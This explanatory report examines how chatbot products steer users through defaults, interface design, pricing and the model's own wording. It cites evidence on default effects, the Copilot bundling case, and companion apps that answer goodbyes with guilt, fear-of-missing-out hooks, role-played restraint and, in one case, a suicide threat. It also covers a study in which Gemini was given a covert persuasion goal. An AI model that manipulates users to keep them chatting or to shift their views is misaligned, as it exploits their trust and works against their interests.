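# Whether conversational AI products steer users toward particular choices through defaults and design

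## What does it mean for a chatbot product to steer a choice?

A conversational AI product is a program that uses a large language model to reply to users in ordinary language, by text or voice. Companies offer these products as assistants, companions and psychological support. Before a user types anything, the company has decided what the program stores, which buttons the screen shows, how warm the replies sound, what the service costs and when it is available. The subject here is whether those decisions change what users do, and whether users are worse off as a result.

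Suppose a person cannot sleep at 2 a.m. and is worried enough to want to tell someone. They can open a free chatbot on their phone, write to a friend who is probably asleep, or wait and call a clinic in the morning. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, happen outside normal clinic hours. Conversations spread evenly around the clock would give nearly the same share, because a clinic that opens nine hours a day on weekdays is closed for about 73% of the week. Still, a great many people evidently do ask a chatbot about their health when clinics are closed. It is harder to know what they would have done without the chatbot.

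A chatbot product may be a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It may also be a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI, which offers a continuing relationship with a character, or a mental-health chatbot such as Wysa, which its maker offers specifically for psychological support. These categories overlap. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) notes that Replika lets people choose "mental wellbeing or stress management" as their reason for using it.

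### Four places where design acts

A chatbot's default settings apply before the conversation starts. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list it as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans. Memory excludes topics such as health or beliefs unless the user allows them. On a free account, Claude may therefore bring up a complaint about work a week later but should not bring up a symptom, mostly because of settings the user never changed.

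Screen layout can also steer a choice. In some long sessions, ChatGPT shows a pop-up that suggests a break. "Keep chatting" is on a large black button. The option to leave is in small text without a button, and its label, "This was helpful", doesn't mention leaving.

The third place a chatbot product can steer a choice is in the model's own words, through its tone, its questions and what it offers to do next. Joshi and colleagues observe that Claude and ChatGPT often end a reply with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and that ChatGPT has recently added teasers about what it could reveal if the user continues.

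Finally, availability and price work together. The chatbot is free and available at 2 a.m. Even if its replies were curt, it would still be the only one of the three options certain to answer before dawn. Price can also influence the user partway through, as when ChatGPT counts down the remaining messages on its better model and prompts the user to upgrade.

### Habits that nobody wrote

Someone at the company chose the black button, but it is less clear that anyone chose the closing question. A developer trains a language model on a huge amount of text and then adjusts it, largely by scoring its replies so that it produces more of the kind that score well. The provider also supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation.

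A system prompt can directly affect whether the sleepless person keeps chatting. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) calls for a warm tone and instructs the model not to ask a departing user to stay or try to get another message from them. Outsiders can rarely check for such instructions. According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, and even it leaves some versions unpublished, including those for chats with web search on.

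Training can give a model habits that appear in none of its instructions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the best-documented example, the tendency of the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained the model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a user selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward for that style tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, however, it grew in nearly the same proportion without the prompt, and later training on the model's own output could reinforce it further.

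Nobody at OpenAI had asked for its models to mention goblins, but a training reward encouraged the habit. A similar process could produce a chatbot that keeps people in conversation with friendly offers to continue, without anyone having decided that it should. This is an inference, since OpenAI traced only creature words, but it is enough to justify treating a conversational habit as a design feature whatever its origin. The provider controls the training and the prompt, and can change both. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and added an instruction against goblins to its coding product.

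### Words for influence

Choice architecture is how options are arranged and presented. For someone who wants to talk at 2 a.m., it includes the chatbot's icon on the home screen, a friend's name two taps away and a clinic's number at the bottom of a web page. A default is what happens if the user does nothing.

A nudge is a change in presentation that shifts choices without removing options or changing their cost much. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A text on dark patterns on the website of the Dutch consumer regulator (ACM, 2023) gives their definition, which is that nudges push people in particular directions but "also allow them to go their own way". The standard example is automatic enrolment in a retirement savings plan, which raises participation by overcoming inertia. A chatbot pop-up that suggests a break is a nudge, but a message limit that users can pay to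 lift is not, because it changes the price of continuing.

A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice that serves the provider at the user's expense, though definitions vary. *SusBench* (2025), a paper about how easily such designs trick AI agents that operate websites, describes them as interfaces that mislead users into choices against their own interests and intentions. Joshi and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any deceptive or manipulative design that "may undermine user autonomy or well-being", whether deliberate or unintentional. Under either definition, anyone who calls ChatGPT's closing question a dark pattern is already claiming that it is deceptive or manipulative, which is usually the point in dispute.

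"Steering" is a neutral word. A design feature steers a choice when it makes that choice more likely than a realistic alternative design would, whether or not anyone intended the effect.

### Compared with what?

The definition only makes sense when a design is compared with a specific alternative. For example, ChatGPT's break pop-up probably steers people towards stopping compared with no pop-up, but probably towards carrying on compared with a pop-up that has two equal buttons marked "Continue" and "Stop for now".

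The same is true of the sleepless person. Suppose that 6 in 100 people who have the free chatbot also write to a friend by the next day (the numbers are invented).

| Alternative design | Share who write to a friend under it | What the existing chatbot does by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that closes at midnight | 9 in 100 | Steers 3 people away from the friend |
| The same chatbot, with replies that suggest telling someone | 15 in 100 | Steers 9 people away from the friend |
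| The same chatbot, with every reply inviting another message | 4 in 100 | Steers 2 people towards the friend |

A critic will cite the second row and the company will cite the third. Both rows are calculated correctly, but the two sides disagree about which alternative the company should have built.

This problem also arises in real experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them one way. Others read static information cards that also leaned one way. On supplements, people who talked with a model that had the covert goal but wasn't told to use manipulative tactics were *less* likely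 to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The model may have been unpersuasive about health. But the supplement cards, which took the form of focus-group reviews, worked unusually well, and the same model might have looked influential if the cards had been weaker.

### Four claims that need different evidence

A chatbot might end a 2 a.m. reply by offering to talk through whatever is keeping the user awake. Critics of such a feature tend to combine four claims: the feature exists, it changes behaviour, the provider intended that change, and the user is worse off.

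A screenshot can prove that the feature occurred at least once. Because a language model's replies vary from session toession, measuring how often it occurs requires counting it across a sample of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to check their public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the tested model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the covert goal.

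To show that a feature changes behaviour, a researcher has to compare people who met it with similar people who did not, ideally by assigning them at random. Such evidence exists for older interfaces. Luguri and Strahilevitz, whose work *SusBench* summarises, found that dark patterns such as hidden information and trick questions substantially raised sign-ups for unwanted services. Counting cues in a chatbot's replies cannot replace this kind of comparison. In the public-policy conversations, more than three times as many replies contained cues under the explicit instruction, yet Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of chatbot users in what they came to believe or agreed to do. The instruction did affect one measure of belief on investments and another on supplements. Some manipulative lines may even put people off, since appeals to fear and guilt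 were correlated with less change in the model's direction, though these correlations were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests.

Saying that a chatbot steers users intentionally is a claim about the company, and most of the evidence for it is internal: the targets a team worked to, the tests it ran before keeping the feature, and the warnings it received. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute intent when an AI system is talking to the user, including the designers' aims, the product's commercial incentives, and foreseeable effects. The paper notes that foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent.

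Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish intent from incentive in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Roughly, there is an incentive for a behaviour when it raises the model's reward in training, whether or not the model ends up acting on that incentive. The user would see the same offer to keep talking at 2 a.m. whether it came from a manager's target for longer sessions, a reward for replies that sound helpful, or imitation of the human conversations in the training text.

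The hardest claim to establish is that the user is worse off. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. Comparing the person before and after a chat can't establish this, because people change anyway. Someone calmer at 3 a.m. than at 2 a.m. might have calmed down alone, and someone still awake might have lain awake regardless. The harm also depends on the user's problem. A chat that replaces a call to the clinic does little harm if the problem is a noisy neighbour, but possibly a great deal if it is chest pain.

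None of the four claims implies the next. For example, a company can intend an effect and fail to achieve it, and a habit nobody intended can still do damage.

### A catalogue of 37 patterns

The taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, is the most systematic list of suspect features so far. Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in other technologies and kept those that seemed relevant to chatbots. They then worked out how each might appear in a conversation, looked for examples in current products, and sorted the patterns into five groups. The total of 37 includes four table rows that have two names each and are counted twice.

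| Group | Patterns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Storing every chat unless the user deletes it |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Marketing a chatbot as a companion that "truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Rewards for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | Discussing a film the chatbot "watched" |
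| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Sending a blurred picture that only a paying user can open |

The groups are based on the type of risk, so they don't match the four places where design acts. For example, storing chats by default falls under data exploitation, while using them for training by default falls under misleading design, even though both are settings.

The taxonomy is valuable as a list of things to look for but provides little evidence about products, and Joshi and colleagues are fairly open about that. They call their illustrations "indicative demonstrations". They have no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments and have not yet seen a chatbot demand payment to avert a loss, but they list both patterns. Some illustrations don't fit their labels well. The one for "Safety Blackmail" is ChatGPT offering to help interpret a lab report while advising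 the user to leave out their name and ID number. Joshi and colleagues also accept that users may welcome many of the patterns in some settings, and they single out only a few, such as playing on emotions and sneaky purchases, as wrong in isolation.

The study's recommendations refer to the "prevalence" of patterns already built into chatbots, which the study did not measure. It cites other researchers' count of how often companion chatbots answer a goodbye with guilt or fear of missing out, but for most of its 37 patterns it gives illustrations and no count. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* goes further, presenting the work as an examination of popular products and quoting Luria saying that dark patterns are common and shape users' interactions with all the major chatbots. That may well be right, but an audit would have needed a fixed set of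 products, a sample of conversations from each and a count of how many contained each pattern. The taxonomy has none of these. It also has no entry for round-the-clock availability, the feature that matters most late at night.

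## Which settings do users get by default, and how strongly do defaults hold?

Two of the patterns in that taxonomy, storing every chat and using chats to train models, are defaults that could have been set the other way. Researchers ran experiments on defaults long before today's chatbots existed, mostly in savings, organ donation, health care and shopping. There is a lot of evidence about defaults, but most of it comes from forms and websites that look nothing like a chatbot.

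Defaults can have a large effect on what people choose. In a 2001 study of American retirement plans by Madrian and Shea, 49% of new hires took part when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites these figures.

### Why people leave defaults alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a setting takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they compare the alternatives with the default, so losing something matters more to them than gaining the same thing. An employee who leaves a pension plan loses future savings, while one who isn't enrolled and joins loses part of each month's pay.

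Users might leave a chatbot's memory on for three reasons. To switch it off, they have to find the setting. They may also assume the company left it on because most people are better off that way. After a few months, the chatbot has stored details of their job and family that they would have to explain again if they switched it off.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which of the three reasons for default effects matters most. Two trained raters scored how strongly each reason seemed to apply in each experiment they had collected. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Effort, the most obvious of the three, made no detectable difference, probably because the experiments hardly ever made opting out difficult. None of them varied effort the way Chile did when it replaced a tick-box for opting out of organ donation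 with a notarised statement. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether effort matters when a switch is several menus deep.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A user who is suspicious of AI companies might therefore turn training off, but only if they know the switch exists. Joshi and colleagues describe it as often hidden and suspect that some users are unaware of it. Users who have never seen the setting can't take the default as a recommendation or weigh what they would lose by changing it. They keep it because they don't know they have a choice, and experiments that show people a visible box may underestimate how strongly defaults hold when the setting is hidden.

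### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, it moved the share choosing an option by 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with 46 showing significant positive effects, ten showing no significant effect and two showing significant effects in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller effects on environmental ones. One speculative explanation is that people hold weaker preferences about products.

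A much-cited analysis of all kinds of nudges by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) found a *d* of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.04. To show how far apart these numbers are, the last column below applies each to a yes-or-no choice where half of people would say yes anyway. The conversion uses the standard arcsine formula, *d* = 2·arcsin√(new share) − 2·arcsin√(old share), which gives a *d* of about 0.82 for the retirement example.

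| Estimate | *d* | Share choosing the option, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 81% |
| All nudges, uncorrected (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 71% |
| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 | 52% |
| "Structure" nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 | 77% |
| "Structure" nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 or 0.23 | 56% or 61% |

Publication bias accounts for much of the gap. With 25 people in each group, a difference in a yes-or-no choice has to be about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, while with 2,500 in each group, about 3 points is enough. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published small studies will be the ones that happened to find big effects. Maier and colleagues estimated how likely different kinds of results were to be published and how much effects grew as studies became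 less precise. They then calculated what the average effect would be without publication bias.

Evidence from government trials is similar. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, assembled 126 randomised trials on 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for government. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. But their comparison excludes changes of default, such as automatic enrolment, so the 1.4-point figure does not estimate the effect of defaults.

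The averages also combine very different studies. One cafeteria study in the Mertens data, which found that diners given larger portions ate more, has a *d* of 3.08. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the size of that figure to how the study measured consumption. Everyone who finished their main course got the same score, so the scores varied very little, and *d* is calculated by dividing by that variation. Measured by calories across the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. It is also debatable whether serving people more food is a nudge.

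The same critique disputes the corrected average. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, and most lie just above zero. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small benefits, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired, in which case the true average would be clearly above zero. Replication Index also calculates the average of the positive effects alone, which is 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model. That figure is less helpful, since an average that excludes negative effects has to be positive. The objection about variation is sound, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges might work even where the average is near zero.

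It is still unclear how much of the default effect remains after correction. Defaults belong to the "structure" group in the table, according to *How Well Do Nudges Work*, a summary of the Mertens analysis. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on that group undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, are about as sceptical of nudges in general but make an exception for defaults. They base this exception on the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

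One comparison does favour defaults. The trim-and-fill method checks a set of results for lopsidedness and adds the studies that seem to be missing. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to the Mertens data, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, the average effect rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Such methods can mislead when true effects vary as widely as these do, so the rise to 0.80 shouldn't be taken literally, but it does suggest that missing studies distort research on defaults less than they distort the Mertens data. Defaults probably have real and often large effects, but 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular setting.

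### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments compare opt-in with opt-out and leave out a third design, in which people have to choose with nothing selected in advance. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports an experiment that included all three. In it, 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default.

The default effect is usually measured as the gap between the opt-out and opt-in versions, which here is 40 percentage points. Compared with a question that had no default, the opt-out version raised donation by only 3 points, while the opt-in version lowered it by 37. This is partly because few people would have declined without a default. But even as a share of the people each version could have shifted, the opt-in effect was larger. It shifted nearly half of those who would otherwise have donated,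 while the opt-out version shifted about one in seven of those who would otherwise have declined.

How much a company gains by training on chats by default depends on how many users would agree if asked plainly. If 80% would agree, having the setting on by default gains the company little over asking. If only 20% would agree, most of the conversations it collects may be there because of the default. Nobody can tell which case applies to a given chatbot unless its users are asked plainly.

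*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on self-regulation, concludes more reassuringly from earlier research that nudges work when people already want the option. The donation experiment fits poorly with this, because the default that went against most people's choice moved more people than the other default did. The paper also reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it. If that holds for chatbots, a notice explaining that training is on would do little to weaken the default.

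### What chatbot users start with

The table shows some chatbots' default settings. The entries on saved chats, training and recordings come from Joshi and colleagues and date from May 2026. Those on Claude's memory and ChatGPT's personality come from the companies' documents, discussed above.

| Setting | If the user does nothing | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved history in ChatGPT | ChatGPT keeps every chat | Delete chats, or open a temporary one |
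| Training on chats, where there is a switch | Usually on | Find the switch and turn it off |
| Training on chats in Meta AI | The company may use them | No opt-out |
| Voice recordings from Meta's AI glasses | The company collects them | Delete them one at a time |
| Memory in Claude | On for individual plans, off for organisations | Change the setting |
| Personality in ChatGPT | The standard style | Select another |

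Payment affects which model a user gets. ChatGPT counts down the messages a user has left on its better model, which implies that someone who neither pays nor waits will eventually be using a weaker one.

These defaults serve different parties. Saved history helps a user find last week's recipe, whereas training on chats mainly benefits the company, at least at first. Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for some customers and off for others. Both defaults are evidently workable, so "off" is a realistic alternative to compare with "on".

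Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the whole history. This is one person's report, but if turning off a setting can destroy someone's files, the default is no longer a nudge in the usual sense, because refusing it can do real harm.

Meta AI has no opt-out from training on chats, so this training isn't really a default. Joshi and colleagues add that Meta AI can also train on information from a person's Instagram and Facebook accounts and on WhatsApp metadata, such as whom they message and how often. They say that avoiding this requires deleting the accounts on all these services. That may mean giving up the app a person's family uses to keep in touch, whereas a ChatGPT user who objects to training has to find the setting that turns it off.

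A chatbot can make users less likely to look for privacy settings by assuring them that their chats are private. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret and asked it to promise not to tell anyone, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff or contractors may read chats. A single test can't establish how common such replies are. Meta AI's "share" button has misled users too, and many who pressed it did not realise that they were making the conversation discoverable by anyone.

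### How many people change a setting?

The share of users who leave training switched on does not measure the default's effect, because many of them might have agreed if asked. In the donation experiment, 82% went along with the opt-out default, and almost as many chose to donate when there was no default. To measure the effect, a company would have to randomly assign new accounts to start with training on, training off, or a question the user must answer. It would then compare the three groups some months later, since users can change the setting at any time.

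The Nerdy personality's 2.5% share of ChatGPT's responses doesn't measure how many users change the default personality, because it counts responses rather than people and covers only one alternative. Many users who didn't choose Nerdy may also have seen the option and not wanted it.

Judging by research from other fields, a training switch that starts on will almost certainly bring in more people's chats than one that starts off. The consumer findings of Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that the gap could be large, but they do not show how large, and they do not justify treating everyone who left the switch alone as having agreed. Handing such choices to AI agents would not solve the problem. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, found that agents shopping on a simulated website also followed defaults,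 though less so when set to reason at length.

### When the assistant comes with the software

People can also get a chatbot without choosing one. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Australian home subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and Outlook. It raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court. The case, described in ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, concerns about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically.

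The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a year's Personal plan on 19 April 2024. The following January, Microsoft emailed the subscriber that it was adding AI features and that the next renewal would cost A$159. On 13 April, Microsoft repeated the price in a second email and said it would charge that amount unless the subscriber cancelled two days before the renewal date. The subscriber did nothing, and on 19 April the plan renewed with Copilot at the higher price.

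Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan, which kept the subscriber's existing features and the old price of A$109, without Copilot. Neither email mentioned it. To find it, the subscriber had to open their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

All three reasons for keeping a default apply here. Renewal required no effort. The emails presented the new plan as the normal continuation of the old one. Anyone who wanted an alternative had to press a button that suggested they would lose Word, Outlook and their online storage, so fear of that loss discouraged people from finding the plan that would have prevented it. In Britain, where the change came in January 2025, subscribers had another reason to keep the new plan. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, existing subscribers had Copilot at no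 extra cost until their current term ended, so they were already used to having it when the higher price took effect.

The obvious comparison is with an email that listed all three choices: the new plan, the Classic plan and cancellation. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, believes that many customers would have taken the Classic plan if they had known of it. That is plausible, because people who did not want Copilot would have saved A$40 or A$50 a year, but it is not a measurement. If all 2.7 million had renewed for a year at the higher annual price, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more in total. The real loss must be smaller, because some of them presumably wanted Copilot.

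Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the same change on 27 July 2026. Its case page, CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), says the CMA has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. A separate CMA investigation covers software for businesses and public bodies, where the employer usually picks the software and the employee gets whatever assistant comes with it. According to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*, that investigation includes the Copilot features in Office applications. CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, a designation under Britain's competition rules for digital markets.

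In Australia, Microsoft offered refunds in November 2025 and has since filed its defence. The court had not yet ruled when the Australian law firm Maddocks analysed the case in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (July 2026). Microsoft accepts that the emails did not mention the Classic plan, but argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, that the emails told customers how to manage their subscriptions, and that a January 2025 blog post did mention the plan. Maddocks thinks the defence will struggle because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader, and these emails seemed to offer only two choices.

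Microsoft also argues that the Classic plan was never meant for everyone. It calls the plan a "retention offer", a temporary product without future AI updates that it showed only to customers who had started to cancel.

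## Do chatbots hold on to users who are about to leave?

Microsoft showed its cheaper plan only to people who were already cancelling. Leaving a chatbot takes much less effort than cancelling a subscription, and most people just close the app. But some say goodbye first, as they would to a person, and a companion app's reply can make it easier or harder to leave.

Julian De Freitas, who studies consumers and AI at Harvard Business School, chose to study goodbyes because they make it very clear that the user wants to leave, as he explains in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026). His team's 2025 study is still the main evidence on how companion apps respond to a goodbye and whether the response keeps users from leaving.

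The team first checked how often people say goodbye, and found farewells in 23.2%, 11.5% and 11.8% of conversations in three separate sets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and in long chats the rate passed 50%. The study's closing discussion gives the figure as "nearly a quarter" of users, which fits only the highest of the three. The remaining users leave without saying goodbye, so a chatbot can't keep them by replying to a farewell.

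### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

For the main audit, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, followed by a farewell picked at random from a list of ordinary ones such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Two people sorted the replies independently and agreed almost every time.

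The best-known result is that 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. That figure covers five apps, which produced 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app whose 200 replies used none. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31.2%. The study's abstract links the 37% to "1,200 real farewells", but the percentage is based on 1,000, and a language model played the user.

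In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than anyone on the team had anticipated. But the average depends heavily on which apps it includes. PolyBuzz used a tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The average counts each app equally, however many people use it.

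The team takes the contrast with Flourish as evidence that an app built for wellbeing behaves differently from one built to retain people. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave with a plain farewell, so the other five could realistically do the same. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because one app can differ from five others in many ways. For example, the team used programming interfaces to start new conversations automatically with Flourish and Chai, the two apps with the lowest rates. If the model received different instructions through those interfaces than in the ordinary apps, some of the contrast would come from the method.

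### Do the tactics work?

The team then ran three preregistered experiments. It analysed data from 3,458 American adults in total, though the figure in the study's summary is 3,300.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people each talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4. A message then told them to say goodbye, and they chose one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten minutes.

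The table combines results from the audit, this experiment and a later experiment on people's intention to quit. The audit column gives each tactic's share of the 374 manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share in audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
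| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
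| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tested tactics kept people in the chat longer than an ordinary farewell did. The claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. They sent 3.60 on average, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary farewell, which is nearly 16 times as many, or a little over 14 times *more*. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone writes back to "Goodbye and take care". The fear-of-missing-out reply gained about three messages and 82 seconds, and the other tactics gained between 26 and 47 seconds.

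The experimenters paid participants to talk with a character they had just met and then told them to say goodbye, so the participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. A real user who needs to sleep might be harder to keep in the conversation, and one who has talked to the same companion for a year might be easier. The experiment shows that the wording of the reply matters, but its 82-second result doesn't predict how long Replika users would stay.

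### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The team then estimated how much of each tactic's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Under every tactic, angrier participants wrote more messages and words but did not stay longer, which suggests short, irritated answers. Feeling guilty or entertained explained none of the tactics' effects.

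The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with an ordinary farewell after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The reply was equally effective at keeping people in the chat after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. So people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which is some evidence against the idea that the reply simply offers them something they like.

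Curiosity explains little of the effect, however. In the second experiment it accounted for 6 or 7 extra seconds and about a quarter of a message, while the same hook had added 82 seconds and three messages in the first. Some of the rest may be due to ordinary politeness. When someone says they have one more thing to say, people normally ask what it is, whether or not they care.

The team read 250 conversations in which people had written at least once more after a chatbot's manipulative reply. In 43% of them the person answered politely, and in 75% they repeated that they were leaving. One person offered to come back after eight that evening. Others objected, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?" All of these messages count as engagement, so a company that tracked only message totals would record a user's struggle to leave as a success.

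### What the company risks

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and saw a short exchange ending in one of the six replies. Intention to quit rose from 46 to 70 for the needy reply ("I need you") and to 74 for the coercive one (the grabbed arm), and people were also much more inclined to warn others about the app.

The "one more thing" reply, the most effective of the five tactics, didn't raise intention to quit at all, and "You're leaving already?", the most common in the audit, didn't raise it significantly. A company that dropped only the tactics that annoyed its customers would therefore remove the clingy replies and keep the cliffhangers. De Freitas suggests in his interview with Karpas that people are bad at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data are less clear, because participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the ordinary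 farewell. They seem to have noticed the manipulation in the "one more thing" reply but not minded it much.

These are reactions to an imaginary app, and the study did not follow anyone to see whether they really quit. But one real user, interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, said that reading about manipulative goodbyes in character chatbots had "started to push me away from those platforms".

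### How many conversations are affected?

If 11.5% of chats contain a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then about 4% of all chats are affected (0.115 × 0.37). More than half of long chats contain a goodbye, so the same calculation gives more than 18% for those. The "one more thing" type of reply is much rarer. It appeared in about 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, so at the 11.5% goodbye rate it would appear in fewer than 1 chat in 100.

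This is only an illustration, because it multiplies figures from different apps. Apps whose users say goodbye more often may resist those goodbyes less often. The two rates also come from different kinds of conversation. The audit tested goodbyes after four exchanges, so it doesn't show whether companion apps resist more or less after a long conversation.

### Sixteen people and their companions

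A 15-minute chat with Jessie is very different from a relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she felt she no longer needed it, but the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI companion, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She did leave, but was too frightened to try such a relationship again. A user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman didn't know. The threat may therefore have come from the role the model was playing, but that doesn't make it more acceptable to send to a customer.

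In a third case, the companion would start quarrels with its user and block her. Winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that people act in the product's interest and against their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, list seven:

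- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
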